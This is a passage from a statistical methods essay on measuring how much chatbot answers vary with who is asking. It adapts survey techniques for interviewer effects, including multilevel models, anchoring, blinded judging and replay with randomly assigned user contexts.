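|---|---|---|---|
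| 1 | 1 | 100% | 12% |
| 10 | 3 | 30% | 14% |
| 200 | 60 | 30% | 28% |

Each user's estimate is a weighted average of that user's own average score and the average for everyone. Statisticians call this shrinkage. For normally distributed scores, the weight on the user's own average is mρ / (mρ + 1 − ρ), where m is the number of conversations. With a ρ of 0.02, that weight is 2% after one conversation and reaches 50% only after 49.

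Shrinkage gives better estimates of individual users' effects, but these estimates are closer together than the true effects, so their spread understates the user variance. The spread of the raw rates overstates it because the rates include chance variation. The right measure is the model's direct estimate of the variance, σ²(user).

### The user share on the latent scale

One way to picture a yes-or-no outcome is as a hidden continuous score that produces a 1 whenever it passes a threshold. In a logistic model, the chance part of this latent score always has a variance of π²/3, or about 3.29. If users are the only random effect, their share of the variance is:

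ρ = σ²(user) / (σ²(user) + π²/3)

In the example above, σ²(user) is 0.25 and ρ is 0.25 / 3.54, or 7%. If the model includes question types and conversations, the denominator also includes their variances.

A ρ calculated directly from the 0s and 1s would be smaller, about 2.5% for the same users, or 5.6% if the average user's chance were 50% instead of 10%. Comparing a latent ρ with an interviewer ρ of 0.02 from raw answers would therefore be misleading. For example, *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) reports that 25% to 29% of the latent variance in the quality of reviewers' comments was between the scientific papers under review, which sounds very large by survey standards. Readers will usually learn more from probabilities, such as the range of 6% to 15% in the example.

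### A study with real participants

Judd, Vaz and colleagues (2025), in *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk*, fitted a similar model to answers from OLMo-2-32b, an openly available language model. Forty-three therapists and trainees played fictional clients. They put 35 prepared statements about suicide risk into their own words, sent them to the model and marked which of five features each of the 829 answers had. The statistical model had random effects for participants and statements. The last column here follows from the published variances:

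| Feature of the answer | Variance between participants | Variance between statements | Participants' share on the latent scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acknowledges the risk | 1.99 | 0.05 | 37% |
| Names a specific resource, such as a hotline | 0.65 | 0.68 | 14% |
| Invites the user to continue | 2.01 | 0.65 | 34% |

These shares are far too large to accept as effects of who was asking. Each participant marked only the answers to their own messages, so a strict marker looks the same in the data as a user who got bad answers. Judd and colleagues expect most of the variance to come from participants interpreting the marking instructions differently. Their data on agreement between markers, from an earlier study, support this. Markers agreed most on whether an answer named a specific resource, which has the lowest participant variance in the table, and least on whether it acknowledged the risk,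 which has one of the highest.

Judd and colleagues also warn that leaving a participant-by-statement interaction out of their model could have inflated the participants' variance. Analysts of chatbot logs should have the same judge score every user's answers, and add a user-by-type interaction if enough users return to the same types.

### What traits explain, and where they matter

If the log records a trait of each user, such as age group, the researcher can add it to the model as a predictor and see how much σ²(user) falls. Suppose an assistant recommends a professional in 8.3% of answers to typical users under 40 and 12% of answers to typical older users, and the two groups are the same size. The gap is about 0.4 in log-odds, which contributes 0.4² / 4 = 0.04 to the variance between users. Adding age would reduce σ²(user) from 0.25 to 0.21, so age accounts for 16% of the original variance.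 The other 84% comes from traits that the log doesn't record or from individual differences that match no obvious trait.

This comparison works for traits that stay the same for each user. Adding a predictor that varies from answer to answer, such as question length, can raise σ²(user), because the chance variance cannot fall below 3.29 and the whole latent scale stretches instead. Both models should therefore contain the same predictors of this kind.

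Data on traits are often missing for many people. Brunton-Smith and colleagues wanted to relate answers in a large British household survey to interviewers' experience, beliefs and personality. The survey had 668 interviewers and 30,685 full interviews. Matching it to a separate questionnaire, which only some interviewers had answered, left 303 interviewers and 17,471 interviews. A company that surveyed its users about themselves would probably lose a larger share.

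A trait such as age may also matter more on some topics than on others. A random slope allows for this by replacing the single age effect with one that varies by question type:

(γ + slope(t)) × age(u)

Here γ is the average effect of age, and the variance of the slopes shows how much that effect differs between types. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026), an experiment on people's judgements, also uses random slopes, letting the effect of the experimental condition differ for every stimulus. Slopes need more data than simple user effects. *Tailored to you* (2026), a study of personalised chatbots over repeated sessions, included a random slope for session only where the fitting procedure reached a stable answer.

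For continuous scores, the model of Brunton-Smith and colleagues estimates each interviewer's separate effects on the average answer and on the spread of answers. Applied to users in a chatbot log, it could identify those who get unusually erratic advice, although advice to people who ask about many different things would look erratic too.

### What the log must contain

A log needs an identifier that links each user's conversations. *EduWild* (2026), a collection of 1,726 conversations with chatbots that teachers set up, has none for its 900 conversations with ordinary users, so it counts each conversation as a separate user. Each user then has only one conversation, so no model can separate the user term from the conversation term.

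Internet addresses are a poor substitute for accounts in identifying users. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* describes the addresses in WildChat as far less reliable than the logins and cookies in the paper's other log, from Microsoft's Bing Copilot. If people in a household or office share an address, their different effects partly cancel, and the estimated user variance is too low. If one person's address keeps changing, that person appears in the log as several users with few conversations each.

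A multilevel model also needs many users with several conversations each. Agnes AI had 9,586 users but only 6,925 sessions beyond each user's first, so at least 2,661 users, and probably many more, never came back. Agnes also kept all of a user's messages in one continuous thread, so material from an earlier session could influence the answers in a later one. The multilevel model would include that influence in its estimate of the user effect.

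Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno (2026), in *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity*, had a more suitable log, with 139,535 sessions from 7,955 WildChat users and a median of eight sessions per user. The median is that high partly because they studied how people's habits develop and so dropped anyone with three sessions or fewer. A multilevel model can keep these people. A user with one conversation provides little information about σ²(user) but still helps to estimate the effects of question types, and leaving out light users would limit the results to people who like the product enough to return.

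### How much overlap the model needs

Users must also share question types. If each user asked about a single topic that no one else raised, the model could not separate user effects from topic effects. A survey has the same defect when each interviewer works alone in a single district.

Schnell and Kreuter avoided this defect by having several interviewers work independently in each area, though no interviewer worked in more than one. A log has the same structure when a group of people asks only about code. We can use the model to compare these people with one another, but not to determine whether a user who gets unusual coding answers would also get unusual travel answers.

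In many surveys the overlap is only partial: each interviewer covers a few areas, and some areas have more than one interviewer. Zins and Burgard tested whether this is enough to separate interviewer variance from area variance. They took the actual assignments from 15 countries in the European Social Survey and simulated answers with known variances, 1,000 times per country. Interviewers covered an average of 1.4 areas in Germany and 17.4 in Albania. In every country, the average estimate was within 2% of the true interviewer variance and within 5% of the true area variance. They conclude that about 1.5 areas per interviewer is enough, but caution that it may not be for categorical answers. Because these results are averages over many simulations, a single survey's estimate could still be far off.

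Yes-or-no outcomes need somewhat more overlap. In simulations, Vassallo, Durrant and Smith (2016), *Separating Interviewer and Area Effects Using a Cross-Classified Multilevel Logistic Model*, found that about three areas per interviewer gave good estimates and that further overlap added little. By analogy, a log would need users who each ask roughly three types of question. The average Agnes user has 1.7 sessions and would have to change the subject within a session to reach three. The simulations had many more interviews per interviewer than most logs have conversations per user, so three types should be taken as a minimum.

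Attributing variance to the wrong source can waste money. The conventional calculation attributes all the similarity within areas to the areas themselves, which implies that a survey in the Czech Republic would need 3,925 interviews to match 1,500 independent ones. When Zins and Burgard separated the interviewers' effects from the areas' effects, the figure fell to 1,707. The money for the extra interviews would have been better spent on hiring or training interviewers.

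### Clustered standard errors

An analyst who only needs a correct margin of error can use clustered standard errors, which are simpler than a multilevel model. The analyst computes an ordinary average or regression, adds up each user's deviations from it, and calculates the uncertainty from the size of those sums. If one user's answers all deviate in the same direction, the deviations accumulate instead of cancelling, and the standard error grows.

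Li and colleagues used this method to compare three six-day periods, with three rows of data for each of the 9,586 users. It does not assume that user effects are normally distributed, or that all pairs of answers from the same user are equally correlated. But it needs many users and becomes unreliable if a few of them supply most of the data. *The anchoring method* lists a closely related method, generalized estimating equations, alongside multilevel models as a standard way to account for interviewer effects after random assignment.

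Researchers can use clustered standard errors to test whether an assistant's refusal rate rose between two months, but they need random effects to estimate σ²(user), which measures how much refusals depend on who is asking.

The two methods also define the effects of traits and versions slightly differently, so their estimates can differ without either being wrong. In a multilevel logistic model, the effect of a new version is the change in log-odds for a given user. An ordinary logistic regression with clustered errors estimates the change across the whole population, which is closer to zero. With a user variance of 2, like the largest in the table from Judd and colleagues, the population estimate would be about a quarter smaller.

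### Estimates of zero

When the user variance is small, the model's estimate of it is often exactly zero. Suppose the true ρ is 0.01 and a researcher has 50 users with ten scored answers each. With normally distributed scores, the estimate would be zero about 35% of the time. A report of zero user variance should therefore include an upper limit, since the data may also be compatible with a ρ of several percent.

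Ordinary significance tests don't work well here because a variance cannot be negative. In the simplest case, the usual test gives a p-value twice as large as it should be. Zins and Burgard used a test designed for this problem and found significant interviewer variance in every country. At the 1% level, the variance was significant for only 19% of questions in Germany, compared with all questions in the Czech Republic.

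Another remedy is a Bayesian model, which combines the data with a prior distribution describing which values were plausible beforehand. It gives a range of plausible variances instead of a single estimate of zero. *Autoscoring Anticlimax* (2026), an analysis of automated-grading studies, refitted its model this way to avoid overconfidence from zero estimates. The prior in *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* puts 95% of the probability on standard deviations below 1.5 in log-odds. With little data, the choice of prior can largely determine the result, so researchers should try more than one.

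Outcomes that almost always or almost never happen cause similar trouble. OLMo nearly always expressed empathy and made general suggestions to seek help. For both features, Judd and colleagues obtained a statement variance of 0.00. In the model for general suggestions, one coefficient had a standard error of more than six million. They published these results for completeness, but the results don't support any conclusion about users.

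### Users who do not follow a bell curve

The normal distribution describes users poorly if an assistant treats nearly everyone alike and a few people very differently. Suppose one user in fifty has log-odds of getting a recommendation two points above everyone else's, which raises their chance from 10% to 45%. This group adds only 0.08 to the variance between users. Under a normal distribution with that variance, a two-point shift would be about seven standard deviations from the average, so the model would assign almost no probability to such users and shrink their estimates heavily.

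A researcher can check for this by comparing the model's predictions with the data, for example by counting how many heavy users have rates above 40%. If there are more than the model predicts, a distribution with longer tails may fit better, or a mixture of two groups, one with large effects and one without. Separate variances for known groups can also help. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* estimates a separate participant variance for each experimental condition. All of these methods need many conversations from each unusual user, because two or three answers are too few to distinguish a large effect from luck.

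### Finding the sample size

For normally distributed scores and equal numbers of conversations, the standard error of ρ is approximately:

(1 − ρ) × (1 + (m − 1)ρ) × √(2 / (m(m − 1)(U − 1)))

Here U is the number of users and m is the number of conversations each. With a ρ of 0.02 and 19,200 conversations in total, the formula gives:

| Conversations per user | Users | Standard error of ρ |
|---|---|---|
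| 2 | 9,600 | 0.0102 |
| 8 | 2,400 | 0.0043 |
| 50 | 384 | 0.0028 |
| 200 | 96 | 0.0035 |

With two conversations each, even 9,600 users give a 95% range of roughly 0 to 0.04 for the user share, which is hardly informative. When estimating an average, such as a refusal rate, new users always help more than extra conversations with the same people. But the user share is better estimated from fewer users with more conversations each, up to around 1/ρ conversations per user, or 50 in this case. Interviewers often have that many interviews already, which may be why Vassallo, Durrant and Smith found that more interviewers improved the estimates for a fixed total sample.

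No simple formula covers a real log, with its yes-or-no outcomes, uneven use and partly shared question types. Zins and Burgard recommend simulating the survey's own structure first, and the same procedure suits a log:

1. Keep the log's record of which user asked which type of question, in which conversation and under which model version, but discard the scores.
2. Choose plausible variances, such as 0.05, 0.10 and 0.25 for users, and generate new scores from the model.
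3. Fit the model to the invented scores with the software intended for the real analysis, since some fitting methods are inaccurate when users have only one or two yes-or-no outcomes.
4. Repeat this about 1,000 times for each set of variances, and record the average estimate, its spread and how often it is zero.

The researcher can then simulate data with a few extreme users, or with a user-by-type interaction that the fitted model omits, to see how far off the estimates are. These checks can be done before paying for a judge model to score any answers. If the simulated estimates are too imprecise, logging for longer will usually help more than sampling more users from the same few weeks, because it gives people time to come back.

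## What else differs between users in a log

Even after a multilevel model accounts for question type and model version, a user variance well above zero does not by itself establish that the assistant's answers depend on who is asking. Users differ in many ways unrelated to what the assistant knows about them. Any such difference that persists across conversations adds to the user variance unless the multilevel model has a separate term for it.

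### What people ask, and how they word it

Topic is probably the largest of these differences. Suppose an assistant recommends seeing a professional in 40% of its answers about health and 5% of its answers about travel, whoever is asking. Maria and Tom each ask it 100 questions:

| User | Health questions | Travel questions | Recommendations | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maria | 80 | 20 | 32 + 1 | 33% |
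| Tom | 20 | 80 | 8 + 4 | 12% |

The gap between Maria and Tom is 21 points, although the assistant treats them identically. If half of all users had Maria's mix of questions and half had Tom's, differences between users would account for about 6% of the variance in the raw 0s and 1s. That is about twice the typical ρ for interviewers, which *The anchoring method* gives as 0.03.

*New Methodologies for the Study and Decomposition of Interviewer Effects in Surveys* (West and Elliott, 2014) suggests a correction for the survey version of this problem. The researcher estimates how likely each respondent was to go to a particular interviewer, given traits such as age, and weights the interview by the inverse of that probability. In the example, Maria asks 80% of the health questions and 20% of the travel questions, so each of her health questions gets a weight of 1 / 0.8 = 1.25 and each of her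 travel questions gets a weight of 1 / 0.2 = 5. Tom's health questions get a weight of 5 and his travel questions a weight of 1.25. With these weights, both users have a rate of 22.5%.

The correction doesn't account for differences in topic within a category. Suppose Maria's health questions are all about chest pain and Tom's are all about vitamins, and the assistant recommends a professional in 60% of answers about chest pain and 10% of answers about vitamins. The same weights would reduce the gap from 43 points to 25, but those 25 points would still be due to topic. Finer categories would help, but as in a multilevel model, fewer users would share each one.

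People also word the same request differently. One user asks whether ibuprofen is safe, and another asks the same thing but lists four other medicines. The second message should get a more cautious answer, and somebody who habitually gives that much detail will keep getting more cautious answers. Users also write in different languages. Models have usually learned from far more English text than Swahili text, so Swahili speakers may get worse answers even if the assistant has no other information about them.

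### What the company changes

Companies update their models, so a person who left in March and a person who joined in April may have used different ones. Paying customers also often get a stronger model, and a free account may switch to a weaker one after a certain number of messages. Since people who pay probably differ from other users in income and occupation, a difference between two models can look like special treatment for professionals. The log should record which model produced each answer, not just the account's plan, because one account may use several models in a day.

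Product experiments are harder to spot from outside. Agnes AI, for example, randomly gave each new user a warm or a concise persona, which the user then kept. Because the assignment was random, each persona should be about as common among men as among women, so comparing the answers that men and women receive is still fair, though the personas add to the user variance. Large companies may run many experiments at once, and a researcher who has only the conversations cannot remove their effects.

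Many products also give the model the date and the user's approximate location. Whether it is legal to record a phone call depends on where the caller is, and whether it is too late to plant tomatoes depends on both location and date. The resulting differences in answers are usually helpful, but they add to the variance between users who live in different places or were active in different months.

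Some differences are deliberate. Chatbot companies often apply stricter rules to accounts that belong, or seem to belong, to minors, and an employer may add its own instructions to its staff's accounts. Suppose 5% of accounts belong to minors, and a rule raises their chance of being referred to a professional from 10% to 50%. The rule alone would make differences between users account for 7% of the variance in referrals. This is a real and intended user-conditioned shift, but an analyst who didn't know about the rule might mistake it for bias. Errors in applying the rule matter more. If a company estimates ages and mistakes a 30-year-old for a 15-year-old, that user gets answers nobody intended them to get.

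### Who stays, and how conversations develop

People who dislike an assistant's answers tend to leave. Suppose half of its users get refusals in 5% of conversations and the other half in 15%, and each refusal has a one-in-five chance of driving the user away. After 20 conversations, 82% of the first half would remain but only 54% of the second. The average refusal rate among those who remained would have fallen from 10% to 9% without any change in the assistant. The log would contain fewer conversations with the users who were refused most often, which makes their user effects harder to estimate. A multilevel model does not correct for this automatically, because it assumes that how much people use the assistant is unrelated to their user effects.

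Later messages in a conversation cause a different problem, because they react to earlier answers. Suppose two people ask the same question and one of them, by chance, gets a refusal. She explains that she is a doctor and then gets a full answer, while the other person never has to explain himself. From the second message on, the two conversations contain different prompts and different information about the user. If a memory feature saves that she is a doctor, the difference will carry over into her later conversations and become part of her user effect. Similarly, users who object to an answer give the assistant a chance to back down that other users don't, which complicates comparisons of sycophancy rates across Claude conversations.

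Adjusting for the length of the conversation or the number of objections could remove some of the effect that the researcher wants to measure, because both are partly results of how the assistant answered earlier. Analysing only the first answer in each conversation is safer, but memory can still influence that answer, and the researcher learns nothing about shifts that build up over a long chat.

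### Total difference and context effect

What counts as a confound depends on what the researcher wants to know. Two quantities are worth estimating, and it helps to name them separately:

- **Total difference:** the average score of the answers Maria received, minus the average score of the answers Tom received.
- **Context effect:** the expected score of the answer to a given question with Maria's user context, minus the expected score of the answer to the same question with Tom's.

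A public health agency studying whether poorer people get worse medical advice from chatbots needs the total difference. If they get worse advice because they use a free plan with a weaker model, the harm is just as real as if the assistant had guessed their income from their names. A court deciding whether an assistant treats women differently from men would be more interested in the context effect, since nobody would blame the assistant for the questions people choose to ask.

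Topic, model version, product experiments and the date can all create a total difference, but they are not part of the context effect. Location and the rules for minors are part of it because they depend on information about the user. Researchers should vary these separately from names and memory. Otherwise, a large but harmless effect of location could hide a small effect of the user's name, or people could confuse the two. A subscription is part of the user context if the model is told that the user is a premium customer, but not if the plan only determines which model answers.

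The context effect also depends on the question. If Maria and Tom are both diabetic and the assistant has a note of this, its answers about dinner may differ greatly from the stateless answers, and its answers about football not at all. A researcher who averages over questions therefore has to say which questions were used and whether each user contributed the same number.

### Writing style

Writing style is both part of the question and a clue to who is asking, so it fits badly into this division. If the researcher keeps the exact words and changes only the user context, the context effect leaves out any shift caused by style. An assistant could give systematically worse advice to people who write in a regional dialect and still pass the test.

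A user's writing style often carries legitimate information about what they need. Someone who writes in short, simple sentences may well prefer an answer in the same style. If we instead rewrite every message in neutral prose and count the resulting change in the answer as a user-conditioned shift, we assume that style carries no such information.

Whether a change in the assistant's answer counts as a response to who seems to be asking depends partly on what the researcher is scoring. If the score measures reading level or length, an assistant that matches the user's style is arguably just answering the question as the user put it. If it measures the recommended dose or whether the assistant recommends an ambulance, spelling should make no difference, and any change is due to the apparent writer. This distinction doesn't settle every case, because a user who writes "myocardial infarction"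 instead of "heart attack" may be a doctor who doesn't need the basic warnings or a patient who copied the phrase from a hospital letter and does need them.

Because no rule separates the two roles of style cleanly, it is better to report its effect as a third quantity. The following procedure is a proposal. The researcher generates answers to each logged message in three versions and scores them all in the same way. Suppose that Maria's and Tom's answers do depend partly on who they are, and that the averages over many repeated answers are:

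| Version of the message | Maria | Tom | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original words, with user context | 33% | 12% | 21 points |
| Original words, no user context | 30% | 13% | 17 points |
| Neutral rewrite, no user context | 28% | 14% | 14 points |

Removing the user context reduces the gap by 4 points, and removing the style reduces it by another 3. The remaining 14 points come from what the two users asked about. Removing the style first could give a different split, because a name might have more influence when the spelling suggests the same kind of person.

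The rewriting is the weak point of this procedure. In Priest's study, accidental changes in phrasing probably mattered much more than the type of writer, and they could account for much of the 3 points here. Having more than one model rewrite each message several times would average out some of these changes. People should also check a sample of the rewrites for lost facts, because dropping "since yesterday" from a question about chest pain changes the question.

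### How survey researchers separated the sources

Interviewers have a similar double role, because they recruit respondents as well as question them. Even a little freedom in recruiting can create large differences. *The Perils of Straying from Protocol* (Ngongo, Frick and colleagues, 2015) describes a survey in an informal settlement in Nairobi with three interviewers. Answers already differed between interviewers in the pilot, and the differences grew after a rule change at the start of the main survey let interviewers talk to the closest neighbour if nobody was home at the selected household. Each interviewer ended up with a different mix of people, as measured by six demographic traits. For example, the two women on the team were less likely to interview poor people, by factors of 2.8 and 7.7.

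To measure how much recruitment contributes to differences between interviewers, researchers need true values for everyone in the sample, including those who refused. They can then calculate three averages for each interviewer. Suppose the people assigned to one interviewer have an average age of 44, those who agree to an interview have an average age of 47, and the ages they give average 48. If all three averages are 44 for the other interviewers, this interviewer's final average is 4 years higher than theirs. Recruitment accounts for 3 of those years, which survey researchers call a nonresponse error, and measurement accounts for the other 1. If the assigned people had already been older than average, that would have been a selection difference.

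West and Olson (2010) took a first step toward this kind of analysis with a telephone survey of people from divorce records, which contained the true answers to some of the questions. The survey assigned cases to interviewers almost at random. They found that when the average answers collected by different interviewers differed substantially, it could be because the interviewers had persuaded different kinds of people to take part. A standard calculation of ρ uses only the respondents' answers, so it would attribute all of that difference to the interviewers' influence on the answers.

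A later experiment in Germany, described in *Designing Studies for Comparing Interviewer Variance Components in Two Groups* (West, 2019), had a stronger design. It drew 480 employed adults in each of 15 areas from a government database of employment histories, 7,200 people in all. Each area had four interviewers, and each of the 60 interviewers received 120 cases at random. Two interviewers in each area read the questions exactly as written, while the other two could explain them in conversation. The plan required each interviewer to complete only about 30 interviews from their 120 cases, so interviewers could easily end up with different kinds of respondents.

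The results depended on the question. Interviewers who could explain the questions differed substantially in the ages of the people they recruited, but for the respondent's longest period of employment in the past 20 years, these interviewers differed mainly in the errors in the answers they collected. West, Conrad and colleagues (2018), in *Nonresponse and measurement error variance among interviewers in standardized and conversational interviewing*, conclude that measurement error tended to be the larger source of variance under both methods across the measures they examined. So West and Olson's warning doesn't mean that most interviewer variance comes from recruitment, though this would be hard to know without the official records.

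The two sources can also offset each other. West found signs that interviewers who read the questions as written had recruited people with different employment histories, but recorded answers that were closer together than the true values. The variance between interviewers is the sum of the two sources' variances plus twice their covariance, so a negative covariance can make the total smaller than one of the two variances. West and Elliott propose a model that estimates both errors and their covariance together, but it needs true values for the whole sample, which they note are rare.

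In a chatbot log, too, confounds can hide a context effect as well as imitate one. Suppose a nurse's questions would get a warning 30% of the time without any user context, compared with 20% for other users. If the assistant has a note of her job and leaves out a third of the warnings because of it, she gets them 20% of the time, like everyone else. The log would show no user effect, even though her occupation changed one in ten of her answers.

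### The anchoring method

Most surveys have neither random assignment nor a record of the true answers. *The anchoring method* illustrates what can go wrong with an example in which two telephone interviewers work different shifts. One interviews 50 people aged 65 or over, and the other interviews 150 younger people. If a researcher attributes this age difference to the interviewers, even though they haven't changed anybody's answers, the data appear to contain only two independent observations about age instead of 200.

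The remedy is a second variable, the anchor, which interviewers are unlikely to affect but which is correlated with the answer of interest. The procedure has three steps:

1. Choose an anchor. For a question about people's health, age is a good candidate, because interviewers can hardly change the age that people give, and older people tend to be in worse health.
2. Fit one model to both variables, with an interviewer term only for the answer of interest.
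3. Use the estimated variance of that term as the interviewer variance.

For respondent j of interviewer i, the model is:

anchor(i,j) = μ₁ + e₁(i,j)

answer(i,j) = μ₂ + interviewer(i) + e₂(i,j)

Here μ₁ and μ₂ are overall averages, and e₁ and e₂ are one respondent's deviations from them. The method works because the model allows e₁ and e₂ to be correlated. Suppose an interviewer's respondents rate their health 0.3 points below average on a five-point scale but are 10 years older than average. If ratings are 0.02 points lower for each year of age, age explains 0.2 points of the difference, and only the remaining 0.1 counts toward the interviewer's effect.

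*The anchoring method* tests this on simulated surveys with 30 interviewers and 30 respondents each. The simulation assigns respondents to interviewers by how much time the respondents spend at home, which is correlated with age and health. When these correlations were strongest, an analysis without an anchor overestimated the interviewer variance by 0.55 to 0.58, where the variance in health between respondents was 1. Anchoring reduced the error to between 0.16 and 0.18. With the weakest nonzero correlations, the error without an anchor was below 0.1, and anchoring removed only about a third of it. Some error remained because age does not capture everything about people who are often at home.

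The method has also had a trial on a large health survey of Americans, conducted by telephone in 2012. The researchers combined age, sex, race and college education into a single anchor for self-rated health. They measured the interviewer effect as a ratio of variances, like the design effect. *The anchoring method* reports these results for the 50 states and the District of Columbia:

| Method | Average ratio | Highest ratio | States with a lower ratio than with no correction |
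|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 2.06 | 8.45 | – |
| Ordinary adjustment for the four traits | 1.85 | 4.17 | 60.8% |
| Anchoring | 1.51 | 3.72 | 88.2% |

In a preliminary analysis of the same survey, West and Elliott used age as the only anchor, and the average ratio fell less, from 2.09 to 1.86. The true interviewer variance in these data is unknown, so a lower estimate isn't necessarily more accurate. The advantage over ordinary adjustment is also surprisingly large. Both methods use the same four traits, and with normally distributed data both estimate the interviewer variance from the variation those traits don't explain. The simulations are therefore better evidence than this comparison that anchoring reduces bias.

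*The anchoring method* acknowledges that few variables can serve as an anchor, which must be both free of interviewer effects and strongly correlated with the answer. Even age might fail the first condition if respondents understate it to an interviewer they like. Without a good anchor, a clean estimate may be impossible, and the paper advises researchers to adjust for as many traits as they can and report how uncertain the result is. The method also assumes normally distributed variables, which sex and college education are not. Like ordinary adjustment, it uses only what the survey recorded, so it cannot replace random assignment.

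### The stateless answer as an anchor

For a chatbot, the stateless answer to the same prompt looks like an excellent anchor. In the adaptation proposed here, the researcher sends each logged prompt to the chatbot again without any user context, scores the new answer, and fits the anchoring model with the stateless score as the anchor and the logged score as the answer of interest. If Maria's prompts tend to produce cautious answers even when the chatbot has no information about her, that caution comes from the prompts.

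The first condition holds better than it does in surveys. Survey researchers have to judge whether a respondent's age is free of interviewer effects, but the stateless answer cannot depend on a user's memory or name if the model never receives them. It does depend on the user's writing style, which remains in the prompt.

The second condition is more troublesome because of sampling noise. The anchoring model estimates how much the logged score rises, on average, for each point of the stateless score. If the user context has no effect, this slope should be 1, but noise in the stateless scores makes it smaller. Let V(prompt) be the variance of the expected scores of one user's different prompts, and R the number of stateless answers averaged for each prompt. The slope is then approximately:

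V(prompt) / (V(prompt) + V(noise)/R)

If V(prompt) is 3 and V(noise) is 1, a single stateless answer to each prompt gives a slope of 0.75, so the model would remove only three quarters of the differences in topic. A user whose prompts normally score 2 points above average would appear to have a user effect of 0.5 points, even if the assistant ignored the user context. Ten stateless answers per prompt would raise the slope to 0.97 and reduce the false effect to 0.06 points.

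There is a simpler solution. Age and health have different units, so a survey researcher has to estimate how one predicts the other. The stateless and logged answers have the same scale, so the researcher can simply subtract one score from the other:

difference(u,j) = logged score(u,j) − average stateless score(u,j)

If the user context has no effect, the expected difference is zero for every prompt, whatever its topic. Noise makes each measured difference less precise but does not bias it. A multilevel model of the differences can estimate how much they vary between users. So the idea of an anchor works well for chatbots, but the anchoring model is unnecessary.

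Subtraction removes differences in topic, wording and language. It also removes the effects of model version, persona and date, provided the stateless answers come from the same version with the same general instructions and date. This may be impossible if the company has withdrawn that version. If the stateless answers come from a different version, an update that made answers about medicine more cautious would look like a user effect for everyone who asks about medicine. It is safer to generate both answers again with one current model, with and without the user's saved context, although this measures the current assistant rather than the one in the log.

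Follow-up messages such as "what about the second one?" make no sense without the earlier turns, so the method works best for first messages. Users who left have no later prompts to resend. The difference also combines the effects of everything in the user context, from a request for metric units to an inference from a foreign name, so researchers have to remove these one at a time to find out which matter.

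The last problem is that each user's average difference still comes from that user's own questions. Suppose Maria and Tom both have diabetes, which would change the assistant's answers to either of them about food, but only Maria asks about food. Subtraction would give them different user effects, although the assistant would treat them identically on any given question. Only an experiment that pairs Tom's context with Maria's questions can remove this difference, as replay with random identities does.

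### Keeping identity from the judge

So far we have assumed that the scoring itself doesn't depend on who the user is. But a judge model that reads a whole transcript can often tell a lot about the user. The assistant may greet Fatima by name or write "since you're a nurse", and the user's messages may be in dialect. A judge that reacts to such clues can make it look as if there is a user-conditioned shift when there isn't.

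Subtracting the stateless score helps with clues in the question, since the judge reads the same question both times. It does not help with clues in the answer, because a name from the user's account can appear only in the logged version. Researchers can hide most clues from the judge in a few steps:

1. Show the judge only the answer and a short, neutral summary of the question, without the user's own words or any earlier turns.
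2. Delete greetings, and replace names, pronouns, employers and places with the same neutral wording in every transcript. Visible gaps in some answers and not in others would tell the judge which ones were personal.
3. Score logged and stateless answers separately and in random order, so that the judge cannot compare the two versions of one answer.
4. Ask another model to guess the user's sex, age group or occupation from the edited text. If its guesses are clearly better than chance, some clues remain.

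The fourth step can be misleading when an assistant's advice does depend on who is asking. If it recommends nursing to women and engineering to men, the advice itself reveals the user's sex, and editing the answers to hide that would remove the difference being studied.

Researchers can also measure the judge's bias directly by inserting different names or occupations into the same set of answers and having the judge score every version. If the average score for 500 otherwise identical answers drops by 0.3 points when one name replaces another, a 0.3-point gap between users with those names may come entirely from the judge. This test covers only the clues researchers think to insert, so it works best alongside the editing.

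Hiding the user's identity makes some judgements impossible. A judge cannot say whether advice about a painkiller suits a pregnant woman without knowing that she is pregnant. A blinded judge should therefore answer descriptive questions, such as whether the assistant recommended seeing a doctor or what dose it gave. A judge who knows the relevant facts, such as the pregnancy, but not the user's name should separately assess whether the advice was right for that user.

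## Replaying the same prompt with a randomly assigned user identity

A researcher can attach a randomly chosen user's context to each logged question and send it to the model again, so Maria's question might be sent with Tom's context. As in interpenetrated assignment, each context gets a random share of the same questions. If the answers still differ between contexts by more than chance would explain, the contexts caused the difference.

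### How to run a replay

The following design is a proposal that combines replay with the crossed model:

1. Draw a random sample of first messages from the log, and remove any that reveal who wrote them, such as a question that begins "as a mother of three".
2. For each message, draw two users' contexts at random from a large pool.
3. Generate two answers with each context, keeping the model version, the general instructions and the date the same throughout.
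4. Have a judge model score all four answers without seeing the contexts.

With 10,000 messages and a pool of 1,000 contexts, this design takes 40,000 answers and pairs each context with about 20 messages. Collecting two answers for every possible pairing would take 20 million.

The researcher can then estimate the variance components by comparing pairs of answers to the same message. Half the average squared difference between the answers estimates V(noise) when both had the same context, and V(noise) + V(interaction) + V(user) when their contexts differed. In the earlier example with four users and three health questions, these two figures would be 1 and 1.83, so the variance that depends on who is asking would be 0.83. V(question), the largest component in that example, drops out because both answers in a pair are to the same message.

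To split the 0.83 between the user and the interaction, the researcher checks whether a context that raises the score on one message tends to raise it on others too. A multilevel model does this automatically. Generating a stateless answer to each message also helps. If Anna's answers are more cautious than Ben's, the researcher needs the stateless answers to find out whether her context adds caution or his removes it.

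Random assignment creates some implausible pairs, such as a 16-year-old's context with a question about drawing a pension. Removing such messages makes the comparison cleaner but limits it to questions that almost anyone could have asked.

### Randomising only part of the log

Face-to-face surveys can save money by randomising in only some areas. In those areas, respondents are randomly divided among several interviewers, while elsewhere each interviewer works alone as usual. *Optimal Estimation of Interviewer Effects for Binary Response Variables through Partial Interpenetration* (von Sanden and Steel, 2008) tested how much this reduces precision by simulating surveys with 100 interviewers, 50 areas and 5,000 yes-or-no answers. The error variance of the estimated interviewer effect was roughly inversely proportional to the share of areas randomised, so randomising a quarter of the areas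 rather than all would about double the standard error.

They also worked out an example with a fixed budget, in which travelling to another area costs four times as much as travelling within one. Without randomisation, the budget pays for 3,283 interviews, but the interviewer effect can't be estimated. Randomising 10% of the areas makes an estimate possible and reduces the number of interviews by only 270. The estimate is most precise when 41% of the areas are randomised, which leaves money for 1,854 interviews. Beyond that point, the loss of interviews outweighs the benefit of more randomisation.

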